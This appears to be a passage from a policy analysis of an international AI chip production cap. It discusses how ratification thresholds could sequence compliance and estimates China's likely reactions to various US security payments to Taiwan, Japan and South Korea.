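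The allies and China could then sign separately but start complying at the same time. Treaties often take effect only once enough important countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed ratification by at least 11 states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, and it took effect in 1989. A chip agreement could require ratification by states with, say, 95 percent of world production, including China, so that Taiwan would not have to cut its output while Chinese factories expanded.

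The threshold would also let a single large producer block the cap. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs ratification by 44 named states and has still not taken effect. Even so, a joint start seems the best of the three orders for Taiwan, which would otherwise take the largest loss before knowing whether China would join.

### Payments that Beijing might tolerate

China's past conduct gives some idea of how it would react to each security payment. After Prime Minister Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan in November 2025, Beijing advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. She had not promised to fight, so an American president who made that promise would presumably provoke a much stronger response. The reactions in the table are estimates.

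| Payment | Who would benefit | Likely Chinese reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Lower troop payments | South Korea, Japan | Little, since no forces change |
| Guaranteed chips and AI models | All three | Mild, but stronger if Taiwan received models useful in war |
| Nuclear-powered submarines | South Korea, perhaps Japan | Protests and perhaps trade penalties |
| Large arms sales | Mainly Taiwan | Strong, possibly including cancelled meetings |
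| American nuclear weapons on allied soil | South Korea, Japan | Strong, probably including trade penalties |
| Presidential promise to defend Taiwan | Taiwan | Very strong, perhaps an end to AI talks |
| Defence treaty with Taiwan | Taiwan | A break in relations and a serious risk of war |

Washington could probably lower Japan's payments for US troops and reserve a share of chips for South Korea while negotiating with Beijing. Taiwan is the difficult case, because it makes no such payments and most of what it wants is near the bottom of the table.

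Three measures might still help Taipei without keeping China out of the cap. The cap could guarantee Taiwan's share of world production, and Washington could make its tariff relief permanent. Money to harden American bases in Japan would also make it easier for US forces to defend Taiwan. China would notice the construction, but no president would have to make a statement about Taiwan that China would need to answer.

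Washington could also promise Taipei that it would not discuss Taiwan's status or arms supplies in any AI negotiation. This would nearly restate the Six Assurances of 1982, which Beijing dislikes but has tolerated for more than forty years. The promise would have some value to Taiwan now that Trump has dismissed those assurances as old, and it would rule out the trade Taipei has most reason to fear, in which the US makes concessions on Taiwan to get an AI agreement. But it would be much weaker than a commitment to fight, so Taiwan might at most delay some planned factories in return.
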